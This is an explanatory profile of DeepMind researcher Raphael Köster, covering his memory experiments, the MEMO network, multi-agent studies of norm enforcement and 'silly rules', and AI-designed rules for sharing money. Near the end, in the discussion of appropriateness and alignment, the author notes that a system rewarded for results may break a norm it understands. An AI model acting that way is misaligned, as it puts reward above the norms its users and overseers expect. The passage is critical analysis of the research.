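# Raphael Köster: from memory research to norms and mechanism design at Google DeepMind

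## Köster's career and research on how memories are combined

Raphael Köster is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who trained in cognitive neuroscience. Papers often print the name as Koster, but the game designer Raph Koster is a different person. Köster's early papers are about human memory and motivation. The later ones are about cooperation: how learning agents come to punish rule-breakers, how an AI system can design a rule for sharing money, and whether AI can help people who disagree find common ground.

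The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Modelling Humans with Neural Networks for Behavioural Mechanism Design* (2025), the notice for a seminar that Köster gave in August 2025, is the source for the job title and the doctorate from University College London (UCL). RankDBLP, an index of computer science papers, lists two papers by Köster from 2026, with regular collaborators Joel Leibo and Christopher Summerfield among the co-authors.

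Köster's doctoral supervisors were probably Ray Dolan and Emrah Düzel, but this is not confirmed. Neurotree's *Raphael Koster*, an entry in an academic family tree that users edit, lists both from 2011. They are also the last two authors on Köster's UCL experiments of 2015 and 2016, and a UCL studentship supported his part in the earlier one. This evidence is consistent with supervision, but co-authorship does not prove it.

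### Action, novelty and memory at UCL

Much of the UCL work was about how motivation changes what people do and remember. Earlier experiments had found that people remember events better when the events predict a reward, but had not fully separated the reward from the action needed to get it. The memory benefit might therefore have come from acting.

To separate the effects of action and reward on memory, Koster, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Basal Ganglia Activity Mirrors a Benefit of Action and Reward*, showed people in a brain scanner 320 photographs of cars, boats, motorbikes and aeroplanes. The type of vehicle indicated whether to press a button a moment later or hold still, and whether a correct response could win £1 or only avoid losing £1. Half the trials ended right after the photograph, so the researchers could distinguish expecting to act from acting. A day later, the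 participants looked through 480 photographs, a third of them new, and judged which ones they had seen.

The 29 people whose data the team kept had better memory for photographs that had been cues to act. Whether they could win or lose money made no difference by itself, but it did in combination with whether they had to act. Their memory was worst for photographs that had signalled a reward for holding still.

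The team then repeated the task with 30 new people and a delay of only 30 minutes. The overall benefit of action was not significant, but the combined effect of action and reward still was. Köster and colleagues concluded that the benefit of action arises while the brain consolidates a memory, not when it first takes the memory in. That conclusion seems too strong. Finding a significant benefit at one delay but not the other doesn't show that the benefit differed between them, and a direct comparison found no significant difference.

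The brain scans were also surprising. The hippocampus, which people need to store and retrieve memories of particular events, was more active when participants expected to hold still, the reverse of the pattern in their memory. Activity in part of the putamen, which belongs to a group of structures that help control movement (the basal ganglia), matched the memory pattern more closely. Köster and colleagues cautioned that such a signal may not be necessary for the behaviour it accompanies.

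The follow-up, *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* (Koster, Seow and colleagues, 2016), removed the wins and losses. Sixty people pressed a button or held back depending on the type of vehicle they saw. Two of the vehicle types always appeared in new photographs, while the other two cycled through four familiar ones. People pressed about 14 milliseconds sooner after a new picture (575 against 589), even though a familiar picture should be easier to classify. The gain was largest when the button press came within two seconds. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about novelty seeking sped up more, with a correlation of 0.31.

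The effect is small, and "absence of explicit reward" needs qualifying because participants knew that their performance would affect their pay, although they got no feedback during the task. Köster and colleagues suggested that a built-in pull towards new things could keep an animal exploring in places where rewards are too rare to learn from.

### Two accounts of inference from memory

None of these publications gives the date Köster joined DeepMind. The novelty paper, from July 2016, lists only UCL and Magdeburg addresses. A paper published a month later lists Google DeepMind and two UCL units as its four authors' affiliations. By September 2018, a press release was quoting Köster as a DeepMind researcher. Köster could therefore have moved as early as 2016, but publication lags behind job changes, so the papers can't establish the date.

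Köster's co-authors on the August 2016 paper included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist there. Köster had already worked with Kumaran on a 2015 paper about reward and memory in the hippocampus, which Neurotree lists as by Loh, Kumaran, Köster and others.

Kumaran asked how the hippocampus can do two jobs that seem to conflict. One is episodic memory, memory for particular events, such as where one parked the car today as opposed to yesterday. To do this well, the hippocampus has to store similar events as separate traces, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. The other is connecting events, for which people also seem to need the hippocampus. Someone who sees a woman driving a car on Monday and a man driving the same car on Tuesday may conclude that the two live together. If the brain stores the two events separately, it still needs some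 way to connect them.

On the encoding account, the brain connects the two events when it stores the second one. Tuesday's sighting reminds the person of Monday's, and the brain stores a blended memory of woman, car and man. On the retrieval account, the brain stores two separate memories and connects them only when someone asks a question that requires both. If the encoding account is right, blending should impair people's memory of the separate events, so good inference should go with poor episodic memory. If the retrieval account is right, people with sharper memories of the separate events should be better at inference.

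Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, tested this with the paired associative inference task. Participants saw pictures of objects in pairs, A with B and later B with C, each pair once for two and a half seconds. They then saw A as a cue and chose between C and an object from another chain. C was correct because A and C had both appeared with B. In a new step, participants said after each choice whether the two objects had appeared together or only shared a partner.

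In the first experiment, 24 participants got 83% of the A–C inferences right and correctly recalled A and B as a pair 83% of the time. For B and C the figure was 57%, barely above guessing, even though they had seen that pair just as often. Correct judgements about the original pairs, including B–C, went together with correct inferences, as the retrieval account predicts. Taken alone, the poor memory for B–C would favour blending, because participants could connect A and C without reliably remembering a pair they had seen. The same pattern appeared when participants were told to keep the pairs apart and did not know that an inference test was coming, though inference accuracy fell to 66%.

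To explain the odd combination, the team used REMERGE, a model that Kumaran and James McClelland had published in 2012. It has one layer of units for single objects and another for stored pairs, with connections running both ways. Activating A activates the pair A–B, which activates B, which activates the pair B–C, which activates C. If the A–B pair, learned first, interferes slightly with the learning of B–C, some activity spreads back to A when B and C appear together, even though A is not on the screen. In the model, that mismatch counts as evidence that B and C were never shown as a pair. So a person can seem to have forgotten an event while its memory trace is still separate and intact.

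REMERGE fitted the data better than three versions of a blending model. The interference assumption was added to fit the lopsided results, which could have given REMERGE an unfair advantage, but the most elaborate blending model included the same assumption and still fitted worse. That model also kept separate traces for the pairs, so it was not a pure blending model. Banino and colleagues acknowledged that other blending models remained untested and that the brain may use both mechanisms.

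### The loop out of the hippocampus and back

REMERGE requires the output of memory to return as input. In *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes* (*Neuron*), Koster, Chadwick and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence of this in the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that acts as the gateway to the hippocampus. Its superficial layers carry information in and its deep layers carry information out. In the standard account, a cue enters the hippocampus, which retrieves a memory and sends it out to the rest of the brain. In the proposed circuit, called "big-loop recurrence", the deep layers also pass the memory to the superficial layers, so that it re-enters the hippocampus as a new cue.

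According to the press release, published by Neuroscience News as *How the Brain Combines Memories to Solve Problems*, 26 young adults were scanned in a 7-tesla scanner, which is strong enough to produce images that separate the layers. They learned pairs of photographs, each made up of a face and either an object or a place. Every object and place appeared in two pairs, with a different face each time, so it linked two people who had never appeared together. In the test, participants saw one face and had to choose which of two others shared its object or place.

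The researchers had trained a classifier, an algorithm that sorts patterns, to distinguish brain activity for objects from activity for scenes in both the input and output layers. They ran it on moments in that test when the screen showed only faces, so any trace of an object or scene had to come from memory. Every theory has retrieved memories leaving through the output layers, so the important question was whether a trace would appear in the input layers, and it did. The stronger the statistical link between deep and superficial layers, the better people did at the inferences.

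The classifier result is good evidence that retrieved information reaches the input side, because the design rules out the screen as its source. The route is less certain. Koster and colleagues wrote that connectivity between the layers "drives" the effect, but functional connectivity shows only that activity in two places rises and falls together. The superficial layers also receive input from the rest of the cortex, so a memory could leave the hippocampus, pass through other cortical areas and return through that usual input. A third region could also send input to both layers.

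The correlation with performance has a similar weakness. People who had learned the pairs well, or were more attentive, might show both a stronger signal and better inferences without one causing the other, and 26 people is not a large group for such a correlation. The caution from the 2015 paper also applies here. To show that inference depends on the loop, a study would have to disrupt the loop and show that inference failed while memory for single pairs remained intact.

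Memories could also be partly organised when they are stored, even if a loop combines them at retrieval. *Pattern integration and differentiation*, a later brain-imaging study, found that while memories were forming, activity patterns within an episode grew more alike and those of neighbouring episodes grew more distinct. This is different from blending two overlapping pairs, but it makes it harder to argue that memories are combined only at retrieval.

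### MEMO

In the press release, Martin Chadwick, the Neuron paper's second author, said he hoped the mechanism could be copied into AI systems. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, including Köster, Chadwick, Kumaran and Hassabis, tried this in *MEMO* (2020). MEMO is a neural network with an external memory, a table of stored facts that it can search before it answers. It differs from earlier networks of this type in how it stores each fact and how it determines when to stop searching.

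Take storage first. An older design, the End-to-End Memory Network, turned each item in a fact into a vector and added the vectors up, after which it is hard to give one item more weight than another. MEMO keeps the items of a fact side by side and learns how to weight them. From each fact it computes a key, used for matching, and a value, which is the content it retrieves. Stack the keys into a matrix $K$ and the values into a matrix $V$, write $q_t$ for the current query, and one look-up, or "hop", is roughly

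$$w_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Kq_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = w_t V$$

This leaves out scaling, normalisation and the parallel copies of this step. The softmax turns the match between the query and each key into weights that add up to one. The output becomes part of the next query, which makes this a trainable version of REMERGE's loop. When asked about A, the network can retrieve A–B on the first hop, then use B to retrieve B–C on the second and so arrive at C.

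A second, small network controls when the model stops. After each hop it receives the number of hops so far and a measure of how much the weights $w_t$ have changed since the last hop. If they have hardly changed, another hop will probably retrieve the same thing. The network outputs the probability of continuing. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An extra term in the training objective penalises the expected number of hops, so the network learns to avoid unnecessary ones.

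The main test was the same inference task that people had done, with photographs from ImageNet and chains of up to five items. For chains of three, the memory held 32 pairs from 16 chains, and the wrong candidate always came from another chain in the same memory, so familiarity did not help. The comparison systems were the End-to-End Memory Network, DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) of 2016, and the Universal Transformer of 2018. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longest inference for each chain length.

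| Inference | End-to-End Memory Network | DNC | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C (three items) | 61.0 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| A to D (four items) | 48.6 | 58.6 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| A to E (five items) | 48.3 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 84.5 |

With two candidates, guessing gives about 50%. Every system scored about 85% or more on questions about pairs that were actually in memory, so the older networks could remember the pairs but lacked the ability to chain them. Banino and colleagues also tested MEMO with parts removed. On chains of three, it scored 73% with separate storage but without the full recurrent look-up, 53% with the look-up but without separate storage, and 98% with both. This fits the theory of the hippocampus, in which inference also requires both separate traces and a loop.

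The match should be interpreted cautiously. In one version that used three hops, the weights moved from the A–B pair to the B–C pair much as the brain models predict, and the authors compared this with the Neuron data. Another version used seven hops and was equally accurate, but showed a very different pattern. A network can evidently solve the task without using the method the brain models propose.

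MEMO is now outdated. Its strongest rival, the Universal Transformer, dated from 2018 and had already solved all 20 of the simple question-answering tasks in the bAbI set, with 0.29% errors against MEMO's 0.21%. On a shortest-path puzzle with densely connected points, MEMO did far better than the other models, getting the first step right 69% of the time against 30% for the DNC, but the DNC did slightly better on a sparser puzzle. These results are for small, purpose-built networks and don't indicate how current models perform. Memory research now also borrows from AI. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* presents a later model of human memory that takes its central idea from language models that look up stored material before they answer.

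### A second line of work from 2018

Köster continued his memory research at DeepMind while also studying how artificial agents behave in groups. The Neuron study was DeepMind research, done with laboratories in Magdeburg. In the same year, Köster, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and others published a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS about artificial agents that are averse to unequal outcomes. MEMO followed in 2020. RankDBLP also lists a paper from that year by Köster, Leibo, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield at a conference on multi-agent systems. The two lines of research overlapped for at least two years, and some colleagues, including Chadwick, worked on both.

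The second line starts from reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

MEMO's stopping rule is a very small case, with two actions (look again or stop) and a reward for the right answer.

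In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment. Each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which change as they learn, so an action that earned rewards early in training may stop working once the others have adapted to it.

The situations that interested Köster and Leibo are mostly social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by not contributing but everyone does worse if nobody contributes. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and can put any number into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player who puts in $c_i$ coins takes home

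$$10 - c_i + \tfrac{2}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3).$$

Every coin in the pot is worth two to the group but only two thirds of a coin to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with more by giving less, whatever the others do. Each player ends up with 20 coins if all three give everything, and 10 if nobody gives. If one player holds back while the other two give everything, that player gets about 23 and the other two get about 13 each.

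Agents that learn only from their own reward are good at discovering this, so they tend towards the outcome with 10 coins each. One solution is to make the agents averse to inequality, as the 2018 paper did. Another is to leave the players as they are and change the rule that splits the pot, as Köster's later work on sharing money did.

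## How learning agents come to enforce norms

Human groups also deal with social dilemmas by punishing people who break the group's rules. Köster studied this with Joel Leibo, using a definition of norms developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Under this definition, a norm consists of a classification of some actions as punishable and group members who punish those actions. The classification and the punishment can come from different sources. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, but private citizens had to carry out the punishment because there were no public enforcers.

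### Fairness and convention

A norm differs from a built-in preference for fairness. Someone who dislikes inequality may share even if no rule requires it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents such a dislike by changing their rewards. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ in a group of $N$, its adjusted reward is

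$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The $\alpha$ term reduces an agent's reward when others earn more than it does, a crude version of envy, and the $\beta$ term reduces it when the agent earns more than others, a crude version of guilt. Because rewards arrive at different moments, the agents compared smoothed totals of recent earnings.

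The main finding was that guilt and envy help in different situations. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Groups of five "guilty" agents kept the apples growing, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, where picking too many apples stops them growing back, one "envious" agent was enough to protect the supply by fining agents that overpicked, though the fines used up much of what the group gained. Harvest had punishment but no norm in Köster's sense, because the envious agent was reacting to others' earnings and not to a shared list of forbidden actions.

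A convention is a pattern that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studied how one can form among agents with different tastes. The agents were "model-free", meaning that they learned from past rewards without planning ahead, much as people form habits. Twenty-four of them planted and ate berries, earning 2 points for their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour, so all the agents would benefit from planting a single colour, but they preferred different ones.

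Köster and McKee's team measured convention by how far the mix of planted colours departed from the mix expected if every agent had planted the colour it preferred. In a long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, the largest group preferred red. Each group planted its own colour at first, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red. Agents could temporarily knock each other out of the game, but no rule made planting any colour punishable.

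### The silly rules experiment

Many norms forbid things that do no harm, such as wearing the wrong colour to a funeral or using the wrong hand for a task. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield called these "silly rules" in 2019, as opposed to important rules, which protect people's welfare. People often take silly rules very seriously. Enforcing them takes effort and has no obvious benefit, so it is puzzling that they are so common.

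Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used a foraging game to look for a benefit of such rules. Each population had 12 learners with separate neural networks, and 8 of them played in each episode of 1,000 time steps. They moved around a small grid, seeing only the pixels near them, and ate berries of 24 colours. A berry was worth 4 points, and there were plenty for everyone. But one colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry was worth only 1 point to that agent.

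Colour was the only clue, and the agent had eaten many other berries by the time its rewards fell. Working out which earlier action caused a later loss is called the credit assignment problem. The agents' discount factor of 0.99 made it harder, since a loss 100 steps away counted for only about 37% of its full value. People face similar problems with food. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra, but the cooks generally can't give any reason for it except tradition.

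The experiment had three conditions. In one, no berries were taboo; in another, the poisonous berry was taboo; and in the third, both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour on the other agents' screens, though not on its own, until another agent punished it by hitting it with a beam.

Firing the beam successfully cost the punisher 20 points and the target 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points.

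| Target | Change for punisher | Change for target | Change for group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishing a rule-breaker earned the punisher almost as much as eating four berries, but the group still lost 20 points overall. A poisoned agent lost 3 points on each berry it ate, so a correct punishment had to prevent agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned to make up for the group's loss. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry seemed to be a pure loss for the group.

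Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. They did learn when it was taboo, and adding a second, pointless taboo led them to avoid it even better. Agents with two taboos broke the rules more often at first, as expected with twice as many forbidden berries, and punished each other more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only one taboo.

The second taboo also kept punishment accurate. Every population soon learned to stop firing at unmarked agents, but some with only the important rule later started again. Köster and colleagues saw no such relapses in populations that also had the silly rule.

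The benefit to the whole group was more limited. The team divided training into ten periods and compared collective return, the group's total reward after losses from punishment. Populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in three periods around the middle of training, and the difference remained significant in two of them after correcting for the ten comparisons. The advantage then faded, so the silly rule helped groups prosper sooner but not permanently.

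The advantage also tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though none of these trends was steady. It was largest with eight players, the number in the standard game, which is a reason not to expect an equally large effect elsewhere.

### Practice at punishing

The explanation is that the agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to avoid taboo berries. An agent can learn from punishment that a berry is taboo only if the others punish reliably, which means spotting a marked agent, chasing it and aiming the beam. A second taboo produces more marked agents, which gives the others more chances to practise punishing.

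That practice helps because chasing a rule-breaker takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, while an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Once the group is good at punishing, an agent that eats the poisonous berry quickly loses 35 points. It can learn from that loss much more easily than from a fall in rewards 100 steps later.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published this argument in *PNAS* in 2022, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The new version added two authors, Richard Everett and Laura Weidinger, and a test of what individual agents had learned. The team took copies of the agents from 20 points in training and put each one in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They timed how long it took to eat the berry or fire the beam, up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn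 during the test. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

Populations that punished more in these tests early in training tended to avoid the poison better later. The correlation between early punishment and later approach to the poison was −0.86 with only the important rule. With the silly rule it was −0.46, which was not significant with 15 populations. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because a population that learned everything quickly would both punish early and avoid the poison later.

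The 2022 paper reports the same test statistics for collective return as the 2020 paper, so it evidently analysed the same training runs and is not a replication. It resolves an inconsistency in the earlier text by identifying the three significant periods as the fourth, fifth and sixth.

In a DeepMind post with the same title, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explained why they had not used ordinary game theory. Game-theoretic models usually start from a table of choices and payoffs, in which "punish" is a single move that a player can select. Players have nothing to practise in such a model, so the effect could not appear. The effect's dependence on practice also limits how far the result applies to people, because agents that must learn to see, move and aim from raw pixels have far more to gain from practice than adults who already know how to scold someone.

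Children may also learn in a different order from Köster's agents. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a 2023 account of how people acquire norms, holds that children first get used to approved behaviour and then react badly to unfamiliar behaviour, so their early enforcement builds on early compliance. This only partly conflicts with the simulation, because a child joins a group whose adults already enforce its norms, whereas the agents all started from nothing. Still, treating the simulation as a model of child development would be a mistake.

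### Where the norms came from

The most serious limitation is that the researchers built the norm into the game, which set which berries were forbidden and rewarded agents for punishing whoever ate them. Köster and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that punishment would evolve, and that the reward for punishing was "hefty". The experiment shows that when punishing rule-breakers is already rewarded, an extra rule can help agents learn to punish. It does not explain why punishing is rewarded in human societies, or why those societies adopted silly rules.

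The result is also less surprising because a marked agent looked the same whichever taboo it had broken, so the skill of punishing was almost certain to carry over from one taboo to the other. People, by contrast, have to recognise a theft and an unsuitable hat as different offences before they can respond to either. The explanation also doesn't require the second rule to be pointless, since a second important rule should have provided the same practice and some protection of its own. The experiment does show that a pointless rule can do more good than harm for a while.

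*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removed part of the limitation by having agents learn from public sanctions rather than from a list of forbidden actions. Every agent could see a public record of who had punished whom, who had chosen not to punish when they could have, and what the punisher had seen beforehand. Each agent used this record to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour.

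The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever they expected the group to disapprove of. If a few punishments happened by chance, other agents could therefore learn the pattern and join in. In two games that required cooperation, the resulting norms reduced free riding and raised rewards, although a group did not always settle on the best norm available. This explains how the classification might arise, but not the motive to punish, which the researchers supplied. Köster's work on sharing money also includes sanctions against free riders, but there an AI system designed them.

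Agents that always train together may also learn habits that work only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 test scenarios to check for this. Köster was one of its ten authors. Because other agents are part of an agent's surroundings, the team could create a new test by training some agents and using them as unfamiliar partners for others. This took much less work than writing each scenario by hand. The tests revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that did not show up in training scores.

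### Appropriateness and alignment

Leibo's group later extended the theory to language models. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) kept punishment central to the definition of a norm but broadened it to include any expression of approval or disapproval. The paper calls behaviour normative when strangers share a conventional pattern of such reactions that encourages it. On this view, a norm contains a convention, because people follow precedent in choosing what to punish. Köster signed on to this position as the eighth of 14 authors, but did not necessarily originate the ideas.

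The larger change is in how individuals make decisions. The earlier agents maximised reward, but Leibo and colleagues now model a person as something like a language model, which takes the situation as input and predicts what someone like them would do.

Leibo's group also argues against "alignment" as a way of thinking about AI. The word usually refers to making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They say that applying it to a whole society assumes that everyone shares some deep objective that an AI system could discover. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They think some disagreements never go away, and that societies survive them because courts, legislatures and norms keep conflict under control. They would therefore rather have many AI systems, each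 adapted to its own community, than one system with a universal standard. For example, swearing may suit an assistant that helps write comedy but not one that teaches in a kindergarten.

Leibo and colleagues argue, in part, that older fears about AI assumed the wrong kind of system. Researchers once worried that a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning would throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody had managed to write common sense into its reward. A language model can already identify which of the two probably belongs to someone. In their account, the most powerful systems came from imitating human language rather than from reinforcement learning, so their failures look more like an actor forgetting a part.

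This argument is weaker than it looks. The robot example concerns only whether a system knows what people consider appropriate, not whether it acts on that knowledge. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to turn language models into assistants when the paper appeared, and they have since relied on it much more to train models for reasoning and long tasks. A system rewarded for results can have an incentive to break a norm it understands. The proposed alternative also depends on alignment in the narrow sense, because a court can settle a dispute about what an AI system should do only if the system then does it.

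Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what a society considers appropriate can be discriminatory, and that some past societies considered slavery appropriate. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) describes a related problem for machines that learn norms from examples. A robot trained on children's stories may pick up outdated ideas about parenting and help to preserve them. Köster's foraging agents had no way to reject a bad norm either, since they enforced whatever the game marked as wrong. Leibo's group relies on healthy institutions to change bad norms over time, which leaves open what an AI system should do in the meantime.

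### A theory of norms without rewards

In March 2026, thirteen authors, most of them from the 2024 group, returned to the theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026). Köster is again the eighth author, and the sociologist James Evans is the last. The paper is mainly about human behaviour, with little on AI policy. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms can be explained without assuming that people maximise any kind of reward. In their account, even careful calculation of costs and benefits is a norm, which economists and managers follow because their colleagues expect it.

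This puts the paper at odds with some of Köster's own work. Leibo and colleagues list the 2020 conventions study and the 2022 silly rules paper among the theories they want to replace, because such models need a researcher to choose the rewards, and small changes in those rewards can alter the outcome. In the silly rules game, for example, if the bonus for hitting a marked agent had been 15 points instead of 35, the punisher would have lost 5 points with every punishment, and the agents would have had no direct incentive to enforce anything.

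In the new theory, a sanction works mainly by conveying information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the remark changes what the friend expects of people in that office, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister. The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can state and must call to mind, from implicit norms, which they have absorbed through repetition. It assigns new explicit norms to the hippocampus and implicit ones to slower learning in the cortex, a division familiar from memory research.

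Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. In the paper's only remark on alignment, they use this to explain why changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, controls its behaviour more reliably than giving it instructions in a prompt.

They consider their theory simpler than its rivals because it has one mechanism, pattern completion, and needs no separate list of preferences. But that mechanism is a network trained on a vast amount of human culture, which already contains the norms the theory is supposed to explain. They accept that the theory explains less about how culture began. Köster's foraging agents had hand-picked rewards, but they started with no knowledge of norms or punishment, so the experiment could show them learning to enforce norms.

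The theory is also so flexible that it would be hard to prove wrong. Pattern completion can produce selfish calculation, habit or self-sacrifice, depending on what the network has learned and the situation it is in. The paper reports no new experiment. It makes two formal predictions, that groups tend to keep established norms and that newcomers adopt them, but many rival theories would make them too.

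## Using AI to design rules for sharing money

In the experiments on norms, the players changed while the rules of the game stayed the same, whereas mechanism design changes the rules. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's choices into outcomes, such as a tax schedule, an auction or a way of sharing a fund. The designer chooses a rule that will lead people to produce a desired result. Economists often do this by assuming that people rationally pursue their own gain and working out which rule would then produce that result. Köster and colleagues at DeepMind instead recorded how people behave and trained a neural network to find a rule.

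The main study is *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Köster and Jan Balaguer were joint first authors, and Christopher Summerfield, who worked at both DeepMind and Oxford, was the senior author. All three also contributed to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later survey that covers the use of neural networks to design auctions and tax policies.

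### Three ways to share a fund

The study used a ten-round game for four players. In each round the players receive coins and privately decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism divides it among them. One player always receives 10 coins. The other three receive equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three players have 4 each and give 3 each. The 14 coins in the fund grow to 22.4. In the table, $c_i$ is the number of coins player $i$ gives, $\rho_i$ is the fraction of their coins that player $i$ gives, and $C$ and $P$ are the sums of $c_i$ and $\rho_i$ over all four players.

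| Rule | Payout to player $i$ | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | $1.6\,C/4$ | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian (by amount given) | $1.6\,c_i$ | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian (by fraction given) | $1.6\,C\rho_i/P$ | 4.07 | 6.11 |

Equal shares create the same social dilemma as the common pot described earlier, with a player getting back only 0.4 of each coin given. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma by returning 1.6 coins for each one, but it leaves the initial inequality in place. The liberal egalitarian rule reflects the idea that people are responsible for their choices but not for where they start. But it can discourage the rich player, who in this example ends the round with 9.07 coins and would have had 10 by giving nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, the poorer players soon learned to give more under this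 rule, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training a designer to win votes

To look for a more popular rule, the team first used pilot data from several thousand people to train virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people play. Each network predicted how many coins one player would give next, based on what all four players had, gave and got back. The networks had a memory, so a prediction could depend on earlier rounds.

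Virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, the coins they started each round with. The team therefore set the probability that a virtual player would prefer rule A to rule B at

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(S_A - S_B)}},$$

where $S_A$ is the player's payout divided by endowment, added up over the ten rounds under rule A. An extra coin therefore counts two and a half times as much towards the vote of a player with 4 coins as towards that of a player with 10. There are also three poorer players and only one rich one, so a designer seeking votes has good reason to favour the poorer ones, as long as the rich player keeps giving.

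The team used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network as the designer. Each round, it received the players' endowments and contributions and set each player's share of the fund. Its reward was the number of votes it won from virtual players against a rival rule. To find a strong rival, the team held simulated elections among a family of rules that included the three in the table and mixtures of them, and the liberal egalitarian rule won. Training took 10,000 updates, each using 512 simulated games under the designer's rule and 512 under the rival. New people then played under the trained designer's rule, and the team could use their games to improve the virtual players and repeat the process.

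The resulting rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. This penalises free riders, who benefit from others' contributions without contributing. The team gave the designer no memory, so it could respond only to the current round, which kept the rule simple enough to describe this way.

### What people voted for

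In the main experiment, people played ten rounds with equal shares and then ten under each of two rules, shown on screen as "referee A" and "referee B". They then voted on which one to play under again for money. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. The last win depended heavily on groups with no inequality, where everyone had 10 coins and the AI's rule got 64.5% of the votes. In the two most unequal conditions it got 47.4%, which Koster and colleagues treated as no reliable difference between the two rules. Their test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the AI but not a loss.

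The preprint (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which has almost the same title, gives separate vote counts for each condition. The AI won 43.5% of the votes when the poorer players had 2 coins each and 51.8% when they had 4. Across the four unequal conditions it won 711 of 1,396 votes, or about 51%. With equal endowments, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules pay the same amounts. The AI's clearest advantage over its strongest rival therefore probably came from penalising low contributors rather than from correcting inequality better. The preprint's counts for the comparison with this rival add up to 1,768 votes, while the published paper has 1,744. The larger total would lower the AI's overall share from 54.5% to 53.8%.

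The team also tested whether the designer needed human data. They trained a second designer on simulated "rational" players, which adjusted their contributions to maximise their own immediate return. In unequal groups, this designer paid mainly the three poorer players. Real rich players responded by giving less, which left everyone with less to share. A majority of people (57.2%) preferred the designer trained on imitations of human play. With equal endowments, the two designers did about equally well.

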